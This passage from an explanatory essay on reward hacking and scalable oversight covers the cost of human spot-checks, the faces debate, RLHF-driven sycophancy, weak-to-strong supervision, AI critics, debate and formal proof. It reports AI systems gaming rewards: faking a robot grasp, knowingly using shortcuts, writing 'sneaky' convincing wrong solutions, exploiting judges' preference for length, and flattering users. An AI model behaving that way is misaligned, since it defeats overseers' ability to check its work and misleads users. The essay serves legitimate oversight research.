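People are also more likely to miss targets that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first study of this effect, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people demand more evidence before they report a rare target, though their eyesight is no worse. This happens particularly when feedback after every answer teaches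 them that "nothing there" is nearly always right. In a test with driving hazards, the effect appeared only with such feedback. Developers who spot-check outputs rarely get this feedback, so they may be less affected. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention, which is a risk for anyone looking through hundreds of images with nothing wrong in them.

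### What it costs to catch one hack

Suppose 1 output in 100 is a hack, and a reviewer checks outputs at random. If the catch rate is c, the chance of catching at least one hack in n checks is

1 − (1 − 0.01c)^n

In this example, one output in 100 is a reward hack. If a reviewer catches 99 per cent of hacks in images and spends two seconds on each image, the chance of catching at least one reaches 95 per cent after about 300 images, which take 10 minutes. If the reviewer catches 50 per cent of hacks in programs and spends ten minutes on each program, reaching the same chance takes about 600 programs, or 100 hours.

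Checking the programs takes 600 times as long, mostly because each review takes 300 times as long. The lower catch rate only doubles the total. A tool that cut each review to one minute would be worth having even if it halved the catch rate to 25 per cent, because the reviewer would then need about 1,200 reviews, which would take 20 hours.

The conclusion also holds if the catch rate for images is much lower. At 70 per cent, as in the experiment with rare targets, the job takes about 430 looks and 14 minutes. If viewers did as badly as the radiologists did with the gorilla, it would take about 1,800 looks, or an hour.

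False alarms add to the work of reviewing programs. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32 per cent of the human patches, all of which their projects had previously accepted. In 600 reviews, reviewers that strict would reject about 190 sound programs along with the three hacks they could expect to catch.

The formula also assumes that every hack has the same chance of discovery. If all the hacks are invisible to people, like CycleGAN's hidden pattern, the catch rate is zero no matter how many times people look.

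### What a program can check

An output can be hard for people to judge and easy for a program to verify, or the other way round. Hong and colleagues point out that a program can often check the answer to a maths or coding problem, but the rewards for image generation only approximate human preferences. Nobody has measured all the kinds of output below on one scale, so the ratings are rough.

| Output | Legibility to people | Machine-checkability |
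|---|---|---|
| Image | High for visible flaws, low for hidden signals or biased sets | Low, apart from simple properties such as file size |
| Robot motion | High if the camera shows the result | High in a simulator, lower on a real robot |
| Small program | Medium, and lower if the code is tangled | High if the tests cover what the program should do |
| Large codebase | Low from a few changed lines | Medium, because tests cover only some behaviour |
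| Informal proof | Low for most people, and slow work for experts | Low until someone translates it into a formal language |
| Formal proof | Low for the individual steps, higher for the statement proved | Very high for the steps |
| Long report | Low without time and sources | Low overall, though a program can check quotations and sums |

A proof checker can verify a formal proof with thousands of steps that nobody wants to read, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted. With images, by contrast, people do most of the judging and programs do badly. Long reports are the hardest of the three to judge because neither people nor programs do it well.

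Automated checks also change which errors people see. Tests remove programs that crash or give plainly wrong answers, so the faulty programs that reach a reviewer have errors subtle enough to pass. Image generation has no filter as strong as a good test suite, so people see crude failures as well as subtle ones. Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of errors in code partly because tests have already removed the obvious ones.

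### The reward differs as well as the output

The largest weakness in any comparison between images and text is that the training rewards differ too. Most of the well-known image hacks come from weak automatic scorers. HPS, for example, did no better than chance at scoring a clean picture above one with broken objects. Training a generator on that score does little to discourage flaws that people find glaring.

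The best text experiment used rewards much closer to human judgement. For programs, Wen and colleagues' reward agreed with an evaluator's verdict almost as closely as a second evaluator did. A model that exploits a reward so similar to a human evaluator is likely to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses too.

The usual result reverses when the kinds of output and reward are paired the other way round. Training on ROUGE, a weak automatic score, produced text that people could see was bad, and training a robot on human comparisons produced a false grasp that fooled the people watching. In these cases, how closely the reward followed human judgement is a better predictor of whether people were fooled than the kind of output is. A few famous examples can't settle the matter, but there is also evidence from within a single kind of output. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead,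 their models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

"Close to human judgement" describes the programs better than the questions, because the reward models for questions were not given the passage, as Chandna and colleagues point out. They also distinguish feedback from paid annotators, which the experiment was meant to represent, from feedback from ordinary users, and they accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products. A fair comparison between images and text would also have to use the same source of feedback for both.

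### An experiment that would separate them

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that isolates the effect of the kind of output. Such an experiment would show judges the same successes and failures in different forms. For example, a model could write short programs that control a simulated robot in a task such as opening the middle drawer, and the simulator would record whether each program succeeds. Some judges would watch a video of the run, others would read the program, and others would read a plain account that fixed software generates from the simulator's record.

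All three forms must contain enough evidence for judges to reach the right verdict. If the account left out the position of the upper drawer, the experiment would test the effect of missing evidence rather than the difference between text and video. The judges should come from one pool, be randomly assigned to a form, and have the same time limits, perhaps ten seconds, one minute and ten minutes.

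The researchers would also have to vary the reward. For each form, they would train one model on a weak automatic scorer and another on a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on that form. Across the three forms, the weak scorers should agree with people equally poorly, and the fitted reward models should agree with them equally well. Every model should also finish training at the same KL divergence from its starting point. Otherwise one form could look worse only because its models had been optimized more.

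If the kind of output itself matters, judges should catch more hacks in video than in code even when the rewards are equally good. If differences in the reward explain why hacks are usually easier to catch in video, that gap should shrink, and models trained on people's verdicts should fool judges more often whatever the kind of output. Both could be true, and the experiment would show how much each contributes.

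The experiment is feasible. Researchers need about 170 hacked outputs in each group to detect a difference between catch rates of 50 and 65 per cent with reasonable reliability. Three forms and two rewards make six groups, and an equal number of sound outputs would show whether judges were rejecting everything. That comes to about 2,000 verdicts, or 340 hours at ten minutes each. Wen and colleagues' human study took 150 hours. Testing shorter time limits as well would add relatively little time.

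The drawer task favours video, because the result is a visible movement. Researchers should repeat the experiment on a task that suits text better, such as sorting a list, which an animation can also show. Long reports would remain untested, since few have a natural video equivalent.

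## Do lessons about reward hacking in vision hold for code and text?

Lessons from vision about how training exploits a flawed reward mostly apply to code and text, but those about how easily people notice and repair the damage often don't, because a picture is usually much easier to check than a program or an argument. This difference was central to a 2022 dispute about computer-generated faces.

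### The dispute over faces

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile. For example, an AI that learned all of them except the dislike of boredom might pursue a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face with no nose doesn't look like a face, yet image generators don't leave out the nose. Grace included eight generated faces that she hadn't hand-picked, and recalled seeing only one bizarre failure, a face made of neon green goo.

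A person writing down human values from memory may leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face may leave out the nose. Grace expected a system that learns from many examples to make smaller errors. She thought such errors might be tolerable, because people's values also differ, and she expected more data to shrink the errors further. She made an exception for an AI that pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own.

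Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that an AI can work out what a face is, but said that the image it rates as most face-like would not look human.

In the online discussion that followed, one commenter called this confused. A face generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and setting every number to zero, its most probable value, gives an ordinary face. A critic of Grace's analogy replied that this produces the most typical face, whereas Soares meant the face with the highest score, which can be very different. For example, the most probable essay under a language model may be a single word, or one word repeated to the end, but someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest for quality.

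### Typical samples and top scores

Both sides can be right about the same generator. Suppose it produces a green-goo face once in a million pictures, and a flawed judge of faces gives that picture the top score. Someone who looks at eight random pictures has a 0.0008 per cent chance of seeing it. Someone who searches ten million pictures for the highest score will find it with probability

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

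Eight good faces are therefore decent evidence about what the generator usually draws, and almost no evidence about what a hard search would find.

Grace's defenders replied that nobody has to search that way. Modern image generators combine a model of realistic pictures with a second model that steers towards the request. In simplified form, they draw pictures with probability proportional to

p(x) · e^(w·s(x))

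where p(x) is the probability of picture x under the model of realistic pictures, s(x) is the steering score and w is the strength of the steering. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with w in place of 1/β. With moderate steering, the pictures match the request and still look real. Maximising the score alone is an old technique that produces nightmarish images, and people seldom do it unless they want something horrifying.

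The critic accepted that the first term keeps pictures realistic, but argued that it does so by favouring typical pictures over good ones. This does little harm with faces, because photographs are full of them. The critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would draw poor or monstrous ones if a classifier steered it towards faces. An AI that must stay close to familiar plans would likewise struggle to do anything very new. A defender answered that a planning system can gradually learn unfamiliar plans by retraining on its own results. The defender's side also conceded that stronger steering in such systems produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

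The image experiments described earlier support both positions. When Stable Diffusion was trained on file size, it drew recognisable animals early on and pure noise after enough training. How far the faces analogy applies to a language model therefore depends on the stage of its training. Learning to imitate human writing is close to what the face generator did. Reinforcement learning is closer to the search for a top score, especially in the long runs without a KL penalty that Lambert describes for reasoning models, so Grace's faces are much better evidence about imitation than about reinforcement learning.

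### When looking right is enough

The critic's second argument would apply even if developers replaced the flawed score with many careful human labellers. People can't always tell whether an outcome is good, so an AI asked to do something hard could fake the result instead, and it would be rewarded if the labellers were fooled. The critic concluded that fooling the labellers needs to be at least as hard as doing the task.

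By this standard, faces are an unusually safe case. A picture that looks like a face to everybody is a picture of a face, so a system can't convince everybody without producing one. Another participant in the debate contrasted this with guarding a diamond, where many situations in which the diamond is gone could look exactly like success to the people checking.

The contrast also exists within vision. A converted brain scan can look normal to a doctor but be missing the patient's tumour. To be correct, the scan has to match the patient as well as look realistic. Most code and factual writing is similar, because its success depends on things the reviewer can't see.

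Rare mistakes can also matter more in code than in images. A developer who finds one monstrous face in a million can delete it and correct the generator, but a program that fails once in a million runs may do serious harm on that run. Developers can learn little from a good average about how bad the worst case will be.

Some readers thought the analogy was irrelevant because they doubted that an AI would act on what people want, not that it could learn it. Grace's defenders answered that researchers in 2009 had good reason to doubt that an AI could learn it, and that developers need an AI to learn human values early enough to train it on them. Reward hacking in code gives the doubters some support. In the machine learning tasks that Prasad and colleagues set, agents often named the shortcut or questioned their method in their notes, but used it anyway.

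### The same formula explains flattery

The formula that predicted which drawer a robot would open also predicts when a language model will become more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, applied it to prompts in which the user holds a false belief. The model can agree with the user or correct the error. Let p be the share of its answers that agree before training, m₁ the average of e^(r/β) over those answers, and m₀ the same average over answers that correct the user, where r is the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty. Under the best policy, the share that agree changes by

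p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

If 30 per cent of answers agree at first, and m₁ is 2 and m₀ is 1, training raises agreement to about 46 per cent. If only 1 per cent agree at first, the same reward raises agreement to about 2 per cent. A model that reliably corrects the error before training is therefore fairly safe from a mildly biased reward.

With gentle training, only the average rewards matter, as they did for the drawers. With harder training, a few extreme scores can reverse the effect. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and 3 in the remaining case. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers average 0.03, and training with β at 1 makes the model less sycophantic. If training is harder and β is below about 0.45, the rare high scores make the model more sycophantic, so a developer who compared only the averages would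 wrongly expect sycophancy to fall.

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias back to the people who compare answers. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can give either group an advantage. If the usual reward model describes the raters correctly, it favours agreement on average when the average of

log(P / (1 − P))

over those comparisons is positive, where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. This isn't the same as raters usually preferring agreement. If they choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average is about −0.1. The reward then slightly favours corrections, because a few strong rejections outweigh many mild preferences.

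The researchers tested how common the problem is by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, or by having the user challenge a first answer with "Are you sure?" They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

The researchers then used best-of-n sampling, drawing several answers from a language model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and rarer on the others. The test wasn't circular, because they had measured the rewards on answers from a different model. For reinforcement learning, however, they report only that a trained version of the model was more sycophantic overall than the version before it.

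Luo and colleagues cite this work and test the formula more thoroughly on robots. In the experiments where they trained only a selector of noise patterns, they compared predicted and actual changes across 26 settings. The rank correlation was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for successes, where 1 means the formula ranked the settings perfectly. They also tried a simpler predictor on the drawer task, the average score of wrong-drawer attempts minus the average score of all attempts, which had a correlation of 0.80 with the change in wrong-drawer openings. How well the reward model initially separated successes from wrong-drawer attempts, which sounds like a more natural measure, had a correlation of only 0.10 with that change.

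The match between robots and text is unsurprising, because the formula contains nothing about cameras or words.

True quality rises and then falls during optimization in text and images, but the image experiments did not test the equations that Gao and colleagues fitted to text. A developer can therefore expect quality to peak, but can't use the peak's position for one kind of output to predict it for another.

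### What a weak supervisor can teach

People who supervise work they can't judge well will give some wrong labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by letting a weak model stand in for the people. They trained the weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the stronger model on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the weak labels recovered:

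(student − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

A result of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's errors did no harm. In one image experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that was right 56.6 per cent of the time. A stronger model scored 74.9 per cent when it learned from correct labels and 64.2 per cent when it learned from AlexNet's labels. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, a result of about 0.42.

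| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Image classification, smaller student | 57.8% |
| Image classification, larger student | 41.5% |
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10% |

Results for images and ordinary language tasks were roughly alike. The poor result was for reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, so the results don't divide neatly into vision and text. The comparison is loose, though, because the image students were different models, and the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of them. In reward modelling, the "correct" answers were also people's preferences, which contain mistakes.

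The kind of error mattered as well as the number. In one set of tests, Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor's accuracy the same and changed which labels were wrong. The student learned to ignore random errors and became much more accurate than its labels, but it copied errors it could easily predict and improved little. For instance, when the researchers flipped the labels of the longest examples, the student quickly learned the pattern.

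Human mistakes about text are often predictable in this way. Raters tend to favour long, confident and agreeable answers, and a capable model can learn all three preferences. Burns and colleagues thought their results might be too optimistic for a similar reason. Their larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, but a future model that predicts people very well might easily copy human errors.

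When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose early in a training run and then dropped as it fitted the supervisor's mistakes. In reward modelling, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

One remedy was to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. This raised typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent with the weakest supervisor and strongest student. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI group, tried several methods in a follow-up, *weak to strong*, and found that only a version of this one showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

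Burns and colleagues used models that are now old. They measured how accurately a student model predicted preferences, but they did not train another model to maximise its predictions, which is the step where reward hacking happens. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail under an intensive search for high scores, as in the dispute over faces.

### Repairs that depend on good labels

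Hong and colleagues fixed an image reward with about 200 labelled examples. This worked partly because an existing model could already recognise broken objects when asked the right question, and partly because people could label the pictures reliably.

Two hundred labels would be less useful for code if they came from people working under the same conditions as the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Suppose 100 of the 200 programs are wrong. At the 47.9 per cent false positive rate that those evaluators reached after training, people would label about 48 of the wrong programs as correct. Many of these would share features such as tangled logic that passes easy tests, so the repaired reward could learn to favour them. More labels of the same quality would only strengthen that bias.

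The check that Luo and colleagues run before training also takes longer for code, because someone has to sort 120 to 512 attempts by outcome. At ten seconds per robot video, that takes 20 to 85 minutes. At 15 minutes per program, it takes 30 to 128 hours, and the person sorting will misclassify some of the hacks.

A good set of hidden tests can supply accurate labels for code without anyone reading the program, and pictures and long reports have no equivalent. With such tests, a repair that takes little effort may work as well for code as it did for images, or better.

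Sycophancy is in between. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief. It subtracts

β · log(m₁ / m₀)

from the reward of every agreeing answer whenever this number is positive. In the earlier example, where m₁ was 2 and m₀ was 1, the penalty is about 0.69β, and agreement stays at 30 per cent. The researchers proved this mathematically and didn't test it in training. To apply it, a developer needs to know which beliefs are false and needs a program that recognises agreement, including agreement that the model only implies by choosing certain facts. Training against that program gives the model a new score to exploit.

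Shapira and colleagues also suspect that users who rate replies to their own prompts will teach models more sycophancy than independent raters would. A user who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that repeats it. This conjecture fits the GPT-4o update, in which OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings.

### Hacks that never reach a catalogue

Collections of amusing failures can make reward hacking look easy to notice. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 stories of surprising AI behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from public sources such as papers and interviews. In one story, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success. Others describe genuine discoveries, such as AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

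These stories are good evidence that AI systems find unexpected solutions in many fields. They can't show how often people miss reward hacks, because such a collection includes only hacks that somebody eventually noticed, thought worth reporting, and submitted or published. It probably favours hacks that are easy to see, since a robot doing something absurd on video makes a better story than a program that returns the wrong answer on rare inputs.

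Suppose image generators and coding agents each produce 1,000 hacks, and people notice 90 per cent of the image hacks and 30 per cent of the coding hacks. Someone who recorded every known case would have 900 image hacks and 300 coding hacks, and might conclude that image generators hack three times as often. The same 300 coding cases could also come from about 330 hacks if people noticed 90 per cent of them, or from 3,000 if people noticed 10 per cent. Collecting more cases in the same way wouldn't show how many hacks there were.

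Having two reviewers search the same outputs independently would help estimate how many hacks they missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 hacks, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the hacks on the first reviewer's list, so they may have found half of all the hacks, which would make the total about 60. Together they found 50, leaving about 10 undiscovered. The true total is likely to be higher, because obvious hacks tend to appear on both lists and make the reviewers look more thorough than they are. The estimate would also leave out hacks that neither reviewer could recognise, like the photograph that CycleGAN hid in a street map.

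## What does this mean for supervising AI on work people cannot easily check?

AI tools can help people supervise work they can't easily check, but the measured gains are moderate, and few experiments show whether they last once a model trains against the improved judgement. Most of these methods, which researchers call scalable oversight, give people something easier to judge. White lines in the scene helped people judge a robot's grasp. People checking a program or a report might get a list of suspected faults, an opposing argument or a smaller question to answer.

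### AI critics

An AI critic lists possible faults in an answer, and a person decides which are real. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Labellers looked for faults with no time limit, and some also saw eight AI critiques that they could accept, edit or ignore. In some summaries the writer had deliberately planted a fault. Labellers found it 27 per cent of the time without critiques and 45 per cent of the time with them, a gap that chance can't easily explain. Complaints made with the critiques were about as likely to be valid. The summary writers judged 71 per cent of them valid, against 73 per cent of those made without critiques.

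Even with help, the labellers missed more than half of the planted faults. A critic can only help with the faults it mentions, and Saunders and colleagues found that their models left some out. They had a model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each summary had a flaw. The second used its written critiques, with a person judging how serious each complaint was. Choosing by the estimates gave better summaries, so the model had information about quality that wasn't in its critiques. Larger models wrote better critiques but didn't close this gap.

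In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to code at OpenAI. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, and checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers then trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, on people's ratings of critiques. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program, so the ten-minute limit can't be the only reason people missed bugs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

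CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases the critique substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6 per cent of the time. The comparison makes CriticGPT look better than it is, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some of those lower ratings may also be based on problems that CriticGPT made up.

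Invented problems are the main weakness of critics. A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by generating many critiques and keeping the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ produces longer lists with more real bugs and more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which setting would make human ratings most useful for training. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as thorough as its own, with fewer invented bugs, because they could delete its mistaken complaints. The programs were short, though, and the study didn't cover bugs that spread across many lines.

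Recent work with AI judges suggests that whether a critic helps depends on how good the critic is and whether the judge checks its claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, adding a critic and a short exchange of arguments lowered the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and barely changed how often it rejected correct ones. A single critique without the exchange worked about as well. In the other two pairings, the critic did not help. It was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise its claims instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a human reviewer who accepts complaints without checking them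 could easily fail in the same way.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and respond to each other to persuade a judge. Training can then reward the winner. The hope is that a debater who lies will lose to an opponent who exposes the lie. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie and the judge can follow the refutation.

The first tests of debate with people were discouraging. They used passages from QuALITY, with human writers in place of AI debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with a passage and one argument for each of two answers. Judges did best when they saw selected quotations without the arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added counter-arguments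 and allowed five minutes. Judges chose the right answer 72.2 per cent of the time with arguments and 74.8 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Debate did much better when the judge couldn't read the passage at all. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters were members of a university debating team, who could read the passage and reveal short, verified quotations from it. Other judges talked to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debate and 74 per cent with one adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the researchers found no difference between the two methods. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a benefit with AI debaters. Judges in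 that study were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with one AI adviser and 60 per cent with only the question.

In the 2022 experiments, judges could look for evidence in the passage themselves. The later experiments hid the passage and judges saw only the lines that debaters quoted, so part of the benefit probably came from debaters finding the right lines in a long text. That would be useful to someone checking a report against its sources. The results are weaker evidence that debate helps a person judge an argument when they can already see all the evidence, as they can with a short program.

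The newest experiments use real topics on which people already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims before and after hearing from AI advisers. Those with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6 per cent of sessions with debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life.

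| Experiment | Evidence available to the judge | Right without help | Right with one adviser | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Passage for five minutes, and quotations | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Debaters' quotations | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Debaters' quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Own knowledge and the advisers' sources | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
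| Carro and colleagues | Own knowledge and the arguments | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

In the last two rows, "without help" means the debate group's answers before the debate. The groups with one adviser started at 61.4 and 51.3 per cent. Carro and colleagues' judges started so low partly because about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic. The debate raised their accuracy to 57.6 per cent, but with two options and about 100 judges, that is not clearly better than guessing. Accuracy on related questions also rose, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. Carro and colleagues report this as the benefit carrying over, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise is no evidence of that.

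Michael and colleagues studied why judges of human debates made mistakes. In 46 per cent of the mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33 per cent, the judge had ended the debate too early. Better debaters and more patient judges could prevent many of these errors. When judges heard from only one adviser, the most common cause of mistakes was that the adviser obscured the evidence, and a more skilful adviser would make this problem worse. Khan and colleagues' results with AI judges fit this pattern. Selecting debaters' arguments for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate, but selecting a single adviser's arguments in the same way made them less accurate.

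Rhetoric can still sway a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits. They then rewrote the speeches of one side, sometimes the true one and sometimes the false one, with jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or heavy use of first impressions. Across 369 people, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 3 to 14. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary bad rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But training also selects whatever sways the judge, so filtering the rewrites this way makes the test more relevant to reward hacking. They didn't test debates where both sides use the same tricks, which might partly cancel out.

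### Debate during training

The experiments with people tested debate on models that hadn't been trained against the people judging them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate during training, with an AI judge. One copy of a Gemini model solved maths problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether each final answer was right. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

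Without the critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and fell, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. With the critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent for a solver that trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

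(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 per cent

of the possible improvement. The steadiness matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

With no word limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. Its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but also prevented longer explanations that might have helped. Human raters also favour long answers, so a debate for human judges would probably need a similar limit. The experiment had no human judges, and its maths problems had definite answers, so it doesn't show that debate would protect people judging a long report.

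### Splitting up the task

Another approach replaces one hard judgement with several easier ones. People who don't have time to read a whole novel can each check the summary of one chapter against that chapter. Another reviewer then compares the summary of the book with the chapter summaries. This fails when the important fact is only apparent from several parts together. If chapter 2 gives a suspect an alibi and a detail in chapter 19 disproves it, both chapter summaries can be accurate even if the second leaves out that detail. The summary of the book may then pass every check even though it names the wrong murderer.

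In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) split the judgement by speciality instead. A heart specialist may not know what disease a patient has but can often say that it isn't heart disease. For a question with K possible answers, each from a different field, the method picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the answer from that field is right, which rules out that answer if the specialist says no.

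These partial verdicts are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. If the system has the correct answer, it has avoided the one that the specialist ruled out. If it is wrong, it has a 1 in K − 1 chance of having chosen the ruled-out answer. Its accuracy A therefore follows from q, the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out answer:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90 per cent of the time is right 70 per cent of the time. A partial verdict carries less information than a full answer, so an equally precise estimate of accuracy needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many partial verdicts as full answers, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. In this example, that is nearly four times as many.

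The formula also magnifies the specialists' mistakes. If 5 per cent of their rejections rule out the correct answer, and these mistakes are unrelated to the system's own, the estimate falls from 70 to about 61 per cent. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, which an open-ended report doesn't have. Yin and colleagues used their estimate to choose between designs for AI agents. Choosing this way could favour agents that share the specialists' blind spots.

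### Training a model to be easier to check

Developers can also train the model to write more clearly. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with school maths problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model then learned to write solutions that the verifier would accept, both correct ones and, when told to be "sneaky", incorrect ones. The verifier trained again on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

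Over the rounds of training, people with limited time got better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the same process that made honest work clearer also made errors more convincing. A developer who uses this method has to be sure which kind of solution a deployed model is writing. The model trained to write clearer solutions also got fewer problems right than one trained only for correct answers.

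School maths was a favourable case because the researchers had correct answers for training the verifier. For a policy report, the verifier might have to learn from people's approval instead. The model could then learn to write what people find convincing, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Its reports would be easier to read, but that would not help people judge whether they were right.

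### Formal proof

People don't need to judge the reasoning in a formal proof. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Its core program, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions and earlier results. Confidence, length and style have no effect on the check, so a model can't get a false step accepted by making it persuasive.

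A reader still has to check what the proof proves. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose someone defines an account's balance as deposits minus withdrawals and makes all three natural numbers. Lean will accept a valid proof that the balance never falls below zero, even if the account is overdrawn. Contradictory assumptions cause a worse problem, because any conclusion follows from them. If a model earns a reward for each proof and also translates the problem into Lean, it can score well by choosing a statement that is easy to prove and doesn't mean what the user intended.

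A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so checking the statement instead still saves a lot of work. The reader can also have Lean list the axioms a proof depends on, which reveals added assumptions and unfinished steps. This approach saves less work for software, because a complete statement has to cover everything users need from the program. Nobody can write a complete statement of what it means for a report to give good advice.

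### Is checking easier than producing?

Most of these methods assume that some form of checking is easier than doing the work. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher and a co-author of both OpenAI papers on critics, has long defended this assumption. Saunders and colleagues compare it to a class of mathematical problems called NP, whose solutions are quick to check even when finding them seems to take a long search. One task in their paper was to choose true or false for each variable in a formula so that every clause was true. Such values can be hard to find, but a single false clause shows that an attempt failed.

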